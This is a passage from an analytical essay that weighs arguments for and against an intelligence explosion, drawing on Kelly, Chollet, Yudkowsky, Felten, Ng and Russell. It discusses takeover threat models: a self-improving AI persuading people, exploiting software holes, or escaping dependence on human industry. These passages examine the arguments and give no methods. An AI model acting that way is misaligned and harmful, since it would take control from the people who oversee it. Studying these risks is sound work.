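Cegłowski hadn't accused Bostrom of that mistake, but his list shows how easy it would be to make. Someone might call a program intelligent because it writes well, then conclude from its intelligence that it can design a better program. Naming the ability needed at each step avoids the mistake. Self-improvement requires skill at AI design, while taking power from people requires other skills, such as predicting and persuading them. An argument that goes from self-improvement to taking power needs a reason to think that a machine with one set of skills would have the other.

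Gray's reason was that people use the same brains to make submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, although natural selection shaped those brains for different problems. Humans can't have evolved a separate module for marine engineering. He concluded that some problem-solving abilities are much more general than others, and that the general ones help with planning and invention, which help to win conflicts. This is good evidence about human brains, but a machine might get its abilities in another way.

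Cegłowski's suggestion that great intelligence brings despair is much weaker. He gave no evidence for it, and a company would have as much reason to rebuild a despairing AI as an idle one.

### The cost of copying a brain

Kelly's third heresy was about the hope of running human minds on computers. Proponents often defend this hope with the Church–Turing thesis, which Kelly took to mean that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time, but no real computer has either. Two different machines may both be able to run a process in principle, but one might take a second and the other a century.

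He concluded that the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on very human-like wet tissue. The closer engineers come to real brain tissue, the more economical it becomes to make a human, "something we can do in nine months". He added that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system of the gut, so a copy of the brain alone would leave out part of how they think.

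Kelly was right that time matters, which is also why computational universality gave Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh so little support. But silicon can be faster than a brain. A pocket calculator adds the same numbers faster than an accountant does, on very different hardware. Kelly also gave no estimate of what copying a brain would cost.

The larger problem with the objection is that a machine can do better than people without thinking like them. As Princeton CITP put it, a superintelligence "only needs to outperform us". Flight, one of Kelly's own examples, supports this. Engineers learned from flapping wings but built propellers and fixed wings, which he called "alien flying", and airplanes now fly faster than any bird. He even thought AI's chief asset would be that it thinks differently from people.

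His third heresy therefore counts mainly against people who expect superintelligence to come from copied brains, a route that Chalmers had also doubted.

If Kelly was right that silicon minds will be unlike ours, that isn't very reassuring, because such minds would be harder to predict. It might also be harder to give them values that match ours, which Kelly wanted to do.

### Are human minds general-purpose?

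In his second heresy, Kelly argued that human intelligence is a very specific kind that evolved to keep our species alive on this planet, and that it would be in a corner of a map of all possible minds. He also argued that engineers can't optimize every dimension of a mind at once. A general-purpose mind, like a Swiss Army knife, would do many things passably but lose to specialized minds at each of their specialties.

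This rule about tradeoffs holds for designs with the same resources. A modern phone is a general-purpose tool, like a Swiss Army knife, yet it does arithmetic faster than any pocket calculator of the 1970s because it has far more computing power. A general AI running in a data center might likewise outperform a human specialist by using more computing power than a single brain has.

Kelly's comparison of general AI with specialized machines also doesn't support his argument. A dedicated chess program may always beat a general AI at chess, but that doesn't help a human player who loses to both. The general AI could also run the chess program itself, as people use calculators.

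A group of specialized AIs might surpass us together even if none did so alone. In his reply to Chollet on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if, from outside, it seems to pursue goals coherently. Kelly imagined hundreds of new species of thinking working with people. Such a world would be safer than one with a single dominant machine as long as the AIs didn't combine against us, but that depends on their goals and on how people connect them, not on how specialized each one is.

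### No free lunch

Chollet argued in November 2017 that general intelligence doesn't exist. In a passage quoted on MIRI's site, he cited in support the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

Three coin flips show why this is true. Suppose all eight possible sequences are equally likely and the first two flips came up heads. The full sequence must be HHH or HHT, and these are equally likely, so nobody can do better than guess the third flip. The same holds for any other first two flips. A rule for predicting the third flip that does better than chance on some of the eight sequences must do worse on others, and over all eight every rule is right half the time. Even after a thousand heads in a row, someone who began by treating all sequences as equally likely must still give tails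 an even chance.

Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but replied that our world doesn't produce all sequences equally often. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times is very likely to land heads again, and a method that exploits such patterns will do better than chance in our world, even if it would do no better than chance in a world without patterns.

He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. Someone who starts out thinking that a coin's frequency of heads is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and then sees M heads and N tails, should assign a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) to heads on the next flip. The table compares this rule with two others.

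| Flips so far | Chance of heads next if all sequences are equally likely | Rule that always gives 73 percent | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 1/2, or 50% |
| 4 heads, no tails | 50% | 73% | 5/6, or 83% |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 50% | 73% | 151/227, or about 67% |
| 7 heads, 93 tails | 50% | 73% | 8/102, or about 8% |
| 8 heads and 8 tails, strictly alternating | 50% | 73% | 9/18, or 50% |

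The fixed rule is ideal for a coin that comes up heads 73 percent of the time and bad for most others. After a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule predicts that coin nearly as well, and it can estimate any other bias too. This flexibility adds little error even when the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn. If a fair coin gives 55 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 56/102, or about 55 percent, instead of 50.

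The last row shows a pattern that Laplace's rule can't detect, because the rule counts heads and tails but ignores their order. A person who sees heads and tails alternate eight times will confidently expect heads next. Yudkowsky therefore considered people more general than Laplace's rule, and the rule more general than a fixed prediction of 73 percent. He ranked Solomonoff induction above people. This theoretical method considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favors those with shorter programs, but no real computer could run it.

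This is a good answer to the theorem. Chollet was right that nothing is general in the sense of doing well on all possible problems. But one method can still be more general than another in a world with patterns, and an intelligence explosion doesn't require more than that. If the theorem ruled out machines smarter than humans, it would also rule out humans smarter than octopuses, because an engineer does no better than an octopus when averaged over all possible problems.

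Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial in *Quickies*, a December 2017 post on his blog, and wrote that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". But he found "some valuable critiques" elsewhere in Chollet's essay.

Coin flips show that "more general" can have a clear meaning, but they don't show how far a real machine could surpass people. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, agrees that the no free lunch theorems are uninteresting, since an intelligence needs to do well only in most environments. It then asks whether generalizing might be very hard for some other reason. Nobody has proved a theorem showing this, but generalizing could still be hard enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.

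### The human brain in an octopus

Chollet also argued from observation that every intelligent system we know is specialized, including Go programs, octopuses and people. He suggested that a newborn human brain put into an octopus at the bottom of the sea might never learn to use eight limbs, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and a mouth that sucks.

In a reply on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky distinguished two ways a brain could be specialized. The part that controls movement might be like the fixed 73 percent rule, which can never learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73 percent, with a strong prejudice, but slowly learns from new flips. If a new coin comes up heads only 7 percent of the time, the second rule's estimate will fall to about 13 percent after a thousand flips and below 8 percent after ten thousand.

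Nobody knows which description fits the human brain in this case, and Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered much. He thought people given a console could probably learn to control an octopus-shaped robot, just as they learn to drive cars and fly airplanes. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on people with years of schooling and a machine that other people built, while Chollet had asked about a newborn.

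The dispute returned in 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that brains can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This last argument is the weaker part of his reply, for the reason Kelly gave about time.

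On the other side, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the paper argues that definitions of general AI either claim true generality, which the no free lunch theorem rules out, or stop at human abilities and so aren't general. The second objection is about the word "general". A machine that could do everything people can do and nothing more might not deserve that name, but it could still compete with people at everything they do.

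### Do abilities rise together?

People ordinarily use words like "smarter" without a precise scale. Scott Alexander defended this in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), using strength as an example. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. "Strength" is a useful word only because these abilities usually go together.

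Mental abilities are also correlated in people. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and compares it with 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. At 0.72, differences in one score account for about half of the variation in the other, which leaves room for many exceptions. Garry Kasparov, once the world's best chess player, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but not extraordinary.

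Alexander also showed that having a loosely defined ability can help someone gain more of it. Suppose someone has locked steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. This "strength explosion" doesn't require strength to be a single exact quantity, and the same is true of intelligence in an intelligence explosion. Alexander said the example shows only that the idea makes sense, not that an intelligence explosion will happen.

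Correlations between mental abilities in people don't automatically carry over to machines. People who do well at one mental task often do well at others, partly because they had better health or schooling, or because of differences in their brains that affect many abilities at once. A calculator does arithmetic perfectly but has no vocabulary. Boaz Barak noted in 2017 that an algorithm could already beat most people on IQ tests and expected one to reach the maximum score soon, but he didn't think we could learn much about its power from this. IQ tests are informative about people because they predict how people will do at other things, and someone has to check whether they do the same for machines.

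The best-known programs of 2017 fit Kelly's view well. AlphaGo Zero was far better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. The large language models that followed were a better test of it, because one system could attempt many kinds of task. Alexander pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, beat its predecessors on both halves of the SAT.

The answer affects how much danger a self-improving machine would pose. If a machine's abilities rise together, one that becomes much better than people at AI research will probably also become good at persuading them and finding holes in their software. If they don't, a machine could improve its own design for years and still be helpless with people, unless its makers also trained it in those other skills.

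## Would the rest of the world slow a self-improving machine down?

François Chollet expected people to build superhuman AI one day. He denied that it could then advance rapidly by redesigning itself, because he thought most limits on progress lie outside any single mind. He titled his November 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility". Kevin Kelly and Maciej Cegłowski had already made some of the same arguments.

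Walsh had asked whether a smarter machine would keep finding improvements, while Chollet argued that outside conditions would limit how fast it could find and use them. If he was right, a machine could beat people at every kind of thinking, including AI design, and still improve at about the pace of the laboratories, factories and institutions around it.

### Brains, tools and castaways

In the passages Yudkowsky quotes on MIRI's site, Chollet starts by claiming that a brain is only one part of a working intelligence, which also needs a body, an environment and an upbringing. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and Chollet writes that they can no longer acquire language once they return. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He argues that improving the brain alone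 does no more for intelligence than speeding up the conveyor belt does for a factory.

Yudkowsky answered that human children have always grown up among people, so natural selection had no reason to produce a brain that could manage without them. The visual cortex also needs light in childhood. He expected that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, we would have evolved retinas that supply their own practice images. Our need for an upbringing is therefore much better evidence about the conditions in which humans evolved than about what a designed mind would need. A machine would still need some experience, but he pointed out that this doesn't mean it would need three decades rather than three days.

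Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in the books, computers, mathematics and science that billions of people built up over thousands of years. He said no individual could create a superhuman AI, and concluded that a superhuman AI couldn't create a greater one either.

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski had illustrated the same idea with *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy of the 1960s. He noted that the castaways included one of the greatest minds of their time, the Professor, who could make a radio out of coconuts, yet they never managed to build a boat. Cegłowski said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again.

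Gray, replying for MIRI, thought this was backwards. He suggested imagining a server farm as an Einstein on every circuit board, with several villages of them in a single rack, rather than as one colossal Einstein. Whatever one learns, the others can soon know too. Adding another Einstein means copying some code, and each starts with everything humanity has written down.

Gray's Einsteins have company and a library, which the castaways lacked, but they still don't have a chip factory. Intel's designers, stranded on the island, would remember how a chip works but would lack pure silicon, precision machines and thousands of suppliers. A rack of Einsteins could order what it needed, so it would do far better than the castaways, though at first it would have to wait for deliveries.

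Yudkowsky doubted that a self-improving machine would depend on the human economy for long. He argued that an agent that could work out how to design proteins of any shape could build its own biology, and he asked why it wouldn't then make self-copying machines and stop needing the economy. Perhaps it would, but the example assumes that the agent has already escaped the bottlenecks, and Chollet was asking how it would get that far.

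Yudkowsky's reply about building AI is stronger. Chollet's conclusion needs a premise such as "no single agent can get much further on a problem than all of civilization has". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had already shown this to be false. Yudkowsky also cited a game in which Kasparov played against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, which Yudkowsky blamed on the slowness of speech, because it makes human brains hard to combine.

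Kasparov's chess game against the forum is a poor model of civilization because everyone in the forum was working on the same task. Civilization gets much of its power from people doing different tasks. Kasparov, for example, could not have built the computers that carried his moves. Deep Blue is a counterexample to the premise, but civilization built it. Machines built by civilization can therefore surpass it at some tasks. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky could show whether designing the next machine is one of them.

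### How long is a machine's childhood?

Cegłowski argued that an AI would need time to grow up, because things in the real world happen over seconds or longer and the first AI would have only humans to learn from, at human speed. He added that more intelligent animals take longer to mature, and concluded that people might have to look after an AI for decades before it was "coordinated enough to enslave us all".

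Gray granted that nine women can't have one baby in a month, but he doubted that learning works like pregnancy, since a machine can take in many people's experience at once. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has 100,000 consultations. According to Gray, Britain's National Health Service handles about that many every 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from one year of its data would gain fifty thousand years of medical experience.

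The arithmetic is correct, but a year of data from millions of patients doesn't show how any of them will be doing ten years after an operation. The data also includes only the treatments that doctors chose to give, and someone has to try another treatment to learn what it would have done.

Gray's other example was AlphaGo. He guessed that before their match it had played about as many training games as Lee Sedol had, though it was about two years old and Lee was 33. His guess looks far too low. According to WGBH's *Computer Learns To Play Go At Superhuman Levels Without Human Knowledge* (2017), AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

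The real figure still supports Gray's conclusion. A machine may need far more practice than a person and still have a short childhood, if the practice runs at computer speed. The childhood also has to happen only once, because engineers can copy a trained system, whereas every human baby starts from the beginning. Cegłowski's argument therefore gives a reason to expect the first such machine to take a while, but much less reason to expect a delay before later copies.

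### Thinkism

Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on The Technium, he imagined people recognizing a smarter-than-human AI on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Believers, by contrast, expected such a machine to solve protein folding within hours, email orders to a dozen laboratories, and have the parts of its first nanomachine two days later.

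His reason was that knowledge comes from experiments, which take calendar time. No machine could discover how cells age by reading everything published about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and the experiments to collect them can't run faster than a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

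Kelly repeated the argument in 2017 and extended his answer to people who hope to replace experiments with simulations. He argued that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and that checking whether the omission matters takes as long as the real process. He also applied the argument to AI itself, saying that inventing new kinds of minds would take data, trial and error, and failed prototypes as well as intelligence.

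*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the 2008 post, argues that some discoveries needed only someone to think of them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but people first saw cells through them in the seventeenth century. The reply also lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from each, run many at once, and choose better ones. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to learn.

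This is a good answer to the strict claim that thinking can't substitute for data. Kelly's physicists might well learn something new without a collider if they reread the old results. The reply is less successful at showing how much faster science could go. Its main historical example is the Second World War, with a list of inventions from those six years (radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers) and a rough guess that innovation ran at three to four times the earlier rate. But that took an enormous effort by several great powers, and some of the work, including radar, was well advanced before the war began. Running experiments side by side also has limits, because it doesn't shorten a trial that takes ten years.

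Kelly expected AI to speed up scientific discovery significantly, and he objected only to the idea of instant results. His examples came from sciences where natural processes limit how fast experiments can go. But an intelligence explosion needs rapid progress in only one science, the design of AI, where experiments run on computers.

### What AlphaGo Zero could test for itself

Yudkowsky relied heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Its lead researcher, David Silver, said it had understood all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over thousands of years and had sometimes gone beyond it. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass the human grasp of how to reason or do science if a program could surpass all that Go knowledge in three days. He added that human civilization had also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

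But Go needs no outside experiments. Its rules fully describe the world the program must master, so Kelly's complaint about simulations doesn't apply. Biology, by contrast, depends on such experiments. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a day-long experiment, running them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. Ten thousand laboratories working at once could finish in about 16 months, but only if most of the experiments didn't depend on the results of earlier ones.

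AI research falls somewhere between Go and biology. Researchers can test a new learning algorithm without waiting for cells to grow, but training a large network takes much longer than a game of Go and uses expensive hardware. Results from small networks also may not hold for large ones.

People at DeepMind wrote AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, and the program used it to get better at Go but didn't improve its own design. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, and said that Go-playing ability had scaled impressively fast without anything he would "remotely consider" a seed AI. The example is therefore better evidence for sudden jumps in capability than for a machine that redesigns itself. Chollet thought civilization as a whole was already in a self-improving loop, so he could accept the example without giving up his thesis, but he would have more trouble explaining why the next jump must be small.

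### Loops that never exploded

Chollet thought we already knew how recursive self-improvement behaves, because we can see examples all around us. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has more soldiers to conquer its neighbors, and richer investors have more money to invest. None of these loops has led to runaway growth. He argued that as one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and opposing forces arise to "squash it". He wrote that no complex real system grows by a constant factor at every step, and that self-improving systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off.

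Yudkowsky replied that "a single glance at world GDP" refutes this. The world economy has been growing exponentially, so everything it needs has either kept up or been replaced. It did not run out of wheat in 1200, for example. When people meet a bottleneck, they look for a way around it, and he expected a smarter agent to be better at finding one.

World output refutes the claim that feedback can produce only linear growth, but it doesn't show that feedback produces an explosion. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who began a series of four skeptical posts in January 2018, explained the difference in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. An economy growing by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. A savings account that pays 1 percent takes about 70, and although it grows exponentially, Felten wrote in his second post that he would never experience a "wealth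 explosion". Computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year for half a century, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase, without fundamentally changing human existence.

Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially for long. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment below the post. He agreed that economic output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but said that almost every measure of human output had accelerated over a much longer period. The human population's growth rate rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and eventually 1 percent, which cut its doubling time from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano expected limits to stop the acceleration eventually, and thought the real question was whether growth could first reach 10 or even 100 percent a year.

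This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side than recent GDP is, because it shows that a feedback loop as large as civilization can speed up for thousands of years. The acceleration has since stopped, perhaps because richer societies no longer have more children, so extra output no longer brings a matching increase in people with ideas. AI could restore this link if companies could add researchers by buying more computers. Chollet had raised the question of whether they would then run into some other bottleneck.

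Chollet was sure that outside limits would slow a self-improving machine down. Yudkowsky called one form of this reasoning "bounded, therefore harmless". His example was a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a flame-resistant jumpsuit. He called Chollet's comparison with robots and investors "precedented, therefore harmless", and replied that neutrons in a nuclear weapon also release more neutrons in a feedback loop, which is dangerous because it is so fast. The supernova reply works against anyone who thinks a limit is reassuring in itself, as Yampolskiy's similar reply did against Walsh. But Chollet claimed that the limits would take effect early, before a machine got far ahead. He didn't estimate at what point, and the supernova analogy provides no way to estimate it.

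### Does science move in a straight line?

Science was Chollet's best example, because he thought it might be the closest thing we can observe to a self-improving AI. Scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, yet he judged progress to be "measurably linear". Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950. Mathematics was not moving much faster than in 1920, and medicine had improved steadily on nearly all its measures for decades. Meanwhile, science took more and more effort, with researchers training for longer and working in narrower fields, much as Allen's "complexity brake" implies.

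Yudkowsky "broadly" agreed about recent history, which was a large concession. He blamed human bureaucracies for much of the slowdown and expected a single unified agent to avoid it. Human brains also can't hold everything science has learned, and each new scientist has to start as a baby, whereas a machine could copy another machine's knowledge.

Copying would remove the burden of training, but it wouldn't help if discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky accepted that this might happen in physics, where there may be only so much to find, but he thought that technology could still go far beyond its present state with the physics we have.

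In a December 2017 response, Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but disagreed with its title and its view of science. He thought scientific progress had been accelerating because it feeds on itself. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He expected this to continue as people used their tools to make better ones, without needing to simulate a population of geniuses. He didn't find a gradual process especially comforting, because he also saw "a nontrivial chance" that people would eventually create a technology that destroyed them.

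Chollet and Barak could disagree about whether science had sped up over the same century because neither had a unit for scientific progress. Counting papers, patents or years of life expectancy gives different answers. Comparing two halves of a century isn't enough to show that progress is "measurably linear". The growth in research effort is easier to establish, and it should worry proponents of an intelligence explosion more. If the number of researchers has multiplied while progress has kept the same pace, each discovery now takes more work than it used to.

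### Thinking a thousand times faster

Chollet also claimed that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky called this startling and proposed a thought experiment in which AI researchers lived in a virtual world where their brains ran a thousand times faster. They could use computers there, but could not do new experiments in physics or biology. He expected them to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. Progress might speed up by a factor of only 50 instead of 1,000, but he thought this would still be far more than today's researchers would gain from computers a thousand times as fast, which would probably speed them up by at most a factor of 5.

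The thought experiment refutes the claim that brains don't matter at all. Taken literally, Chollet's sentence implies that researchers with a thousand years to think would achieve no more than researchers with one. The thought experiment is much less convincing as an estimate of how much faster research would go. If half the time on a two-year project is spent waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster shortens the project to a year and about nine hours. For the project to go 50 times faster, waiting could take up only about 2 percent of the original time.

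Yudkowsky reached the higher figure by assuming that his researchers would change the way they work. When thinking time is plentiful and computing is scarce, it makes sense to spend a subjective month designing an experiment that needs an hour of computer time. How far researchers can substitute thought for computing is an empirical question, and neither Yudkowsky's guess of 50 nor Chollet's implied figure of 1 was based on measurement.

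### What another doubling of research buys

A simple growth model shows what the two sides disagreed about. Let S be the capability of AI, measured by how much research it can do in a month, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that

S = R^r.

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of doublings of capability that one doubling of R buys. If r is 2, doubling R makes the AI four times as capable. If r is 1/2, R has to quadruple before capability doubles. Once AI does the research, its capability is also the speed at which R grows:

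dR/dt = S.

R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for S to double. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the AI doing it is twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research, r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as capable | Kind of growth |
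|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | About 25 years | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 3.3 years | Faster than exponential |

All four rows describe an AI that improves itself without human help. An r of 1/2 gives Chollet's linear progress. An r of 1 gives growth like that of the modern world economy, so GDP is evidence against Chollet's "linear" but doesn't establish an explosion. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if r is greater than 1. With an r of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 article, and here that time is 41 months.

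The starting speed matters as well. If r were only 1/2 but the first doubling took a week, growth would be linear, but the AI would still become 64 times as capable in 63 weeks, which would alarm people living through it. Exponential growth with a doubling time of 23 years would leave plenty of time to react.

Bottlenecks raise the value of r that an explosion requires. The table assumes that an AI twice as capable does research twice as fast, even when it has to wait for experiments. If each doubling of capability instead sped research up by only 41 percent, a factor of √2, r would have to exceed 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last. Yudkowsky guessed that a thousandfold increase in thinking speed would yield a fiftyfold increase in progress, which is about 48 percent per doubling. If the same held for capability in general, r would have to exceed about 1.8. If experiments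 ran at a fixed rate that no amount of intelligence could change, no value of r would produce an explosion. This last case is the extreme version of Kelly's argument, though Kelly himself expected AI to speed things up.

In his second post for CITP, Felten proposed a pessimistic version of such a model. He started from computer chess, where ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is similar, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow with time T like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. This corresponds to an r just over 1/2 in the model above.

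However, the chess evidence depends on the scale used to measure skill. Felten used Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above another is expected to score about 64 percent against them. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Elo may be the natural measure of chess skill, as Felten thought, but the relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much useful research a machine does, and chess ratings don't show how that grows.

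Felten admitted that nobody could be sure whether machine design resembles chess, but he found such diminishing returns very plausible. He concluded that the burden of proof was on people who predict an explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly concluded that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". Chollet claimed more than he could prove. To call an intelligence explosion impossible, he needed a reason why r must stay below the threshold, but he offered only examples of systems in which it seemed to. Yudkowsky said that he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion.

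## Was it too early to worry?

Andrew Ng thought that any machine worth fearing was so far off that nobody could usefully prepare for it yet. He compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he repeated the comparison for two years.

### What Ng said about Mars

Garling (2015) interviewed Ng at the Re:Work Deep Learning Summit in San Francisco for *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, published on 2 February. In a follow-up email, which did not mention Mars, Ng called fears of "evil killer robots" overblown and the hype about them "an unnecessary distraction" from the threat to jobs, such as those of America's 3.5 million truck drivers.

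He did so by the end of the month, in an interview with the website Fusion that Siegel (2015) shared on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February. The interview, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, contains a much fuller version of his remark than people usually quote. Ng said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, "when hopefully we've colonized Mars", overcrowding might be a serious problem and people might be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

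Ng's later versions of the Mars line were shorter. On 9 March 2016, hours after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, he spoke at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he gave the line in one sentence and said he didn't object to a committee that wanted to study the danger, "but I don't want to be on it". Lynch (2017) reported in March 2017 that he had used the line again at Stanford. By November, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) were quoting a version in *AI's Promise and Risks* that ended "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

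Ng made three separate claims: the danger is remote, nobody can do useful work on it now, and people should focus on other problems, mainly job loss. A person can accept one of these without the others. Someone might expect dangerous AI in 200 years and still think early research would help, or expect it in 20 years and have no idea where to begin.

As evidence for the first claim, he pointed out that translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". This was a good reason to think something was missing in 2015, but it doesn't show how long the missing ideas would take to find. Walsh himself guessed that superhuman machines were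 30 or 40 years away.

In his August 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called Ng's view "the techno-skeptic position, eloquently articulated by Andrew Ng" (quoted on Quotewise). The label fits Ng's view of human-level AI, but he wasn't skeptical about the AI he was building. At Stanford he said he could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform within several years. The label also doesn't fit Walsh or Chollet, who both expected superhuman machines.

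### An asteroid, a spaceship and the air on Mars

In the October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answered Ng by name with two analogies. In the first, astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it, because nobody knows in advance how long the work will take. When to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives.

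In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky credited Russell with a similar analogy about aliens. If we picked up radio signals, saw a spaceship through our telescopes and knew it would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky added that anyone who preferred to wait should have a schedule showing what to start and when, and that anyone who had looked for ways to prepare and found none should be alarmed, not relaxed.

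Both analogies are enough to refute a general rule that distant problems can wait, but they don't show that AI is near. The asteroid and the spaceship have known arrival dates within fifty years, whereas Ng was talking about centuries and was unsure of even that. Most people would carry on as normal if the spaceship were due in the year 2900.

The asteroid is also a poor match for Ng's second claim. Astronomers understand asteroids and know that the remedy is to push one off course. But someone in 1800 who had foreseen computer viruses could not have written antivirus software. The aliens are a fairer comparison, because we wouldn't know what they could do or what they wanted.

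Russell also revised Ng's Mars analogy. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, but companies and governments are already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to send everyone to Mars without first asking what they would breathe, drink or eat there.

Overcrowding on Mars would build up over generations, so settlers could see it coming and deal with it then, but they would need air as soon as the first ship landed. AI is more like the air problem if the first very capable machine can do irreversible harm, and more like overcrowding if people can correct early machines and learn from the mistakes. Which comparison fits better depends mostly on how fast the takeoff is and whether the machines accept correction, and neither analogy helps answer those questions.

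None of the three analogies is about Ng's claim that attention has better uses. His remark about committees makes that claim quite modest, since he could work on speech recognition while others studied the danger.

### When does early work pay?

Russell's principle is that if dangerous AI arrives in A years and the safety work takes L years, people have to start the work within A − L years. Ng discussed only A and left out how long the safety work would take.

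Nobody knows either number, and the uncertainty changes the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 20, 50, 100 or 300 years, and that the work is equally likely to take 10, 30 or 60 years. The table shows how many years people could wait and still finish in time. A negative number means they are already late.

| Dangerous AI arrives in | Work takes 10 years | Work takes 30 years | Work takes 60 years |
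|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 | −10 | −40 |
| 50 years | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| 100 years | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| 300 years | 290 | 270 | 240 |

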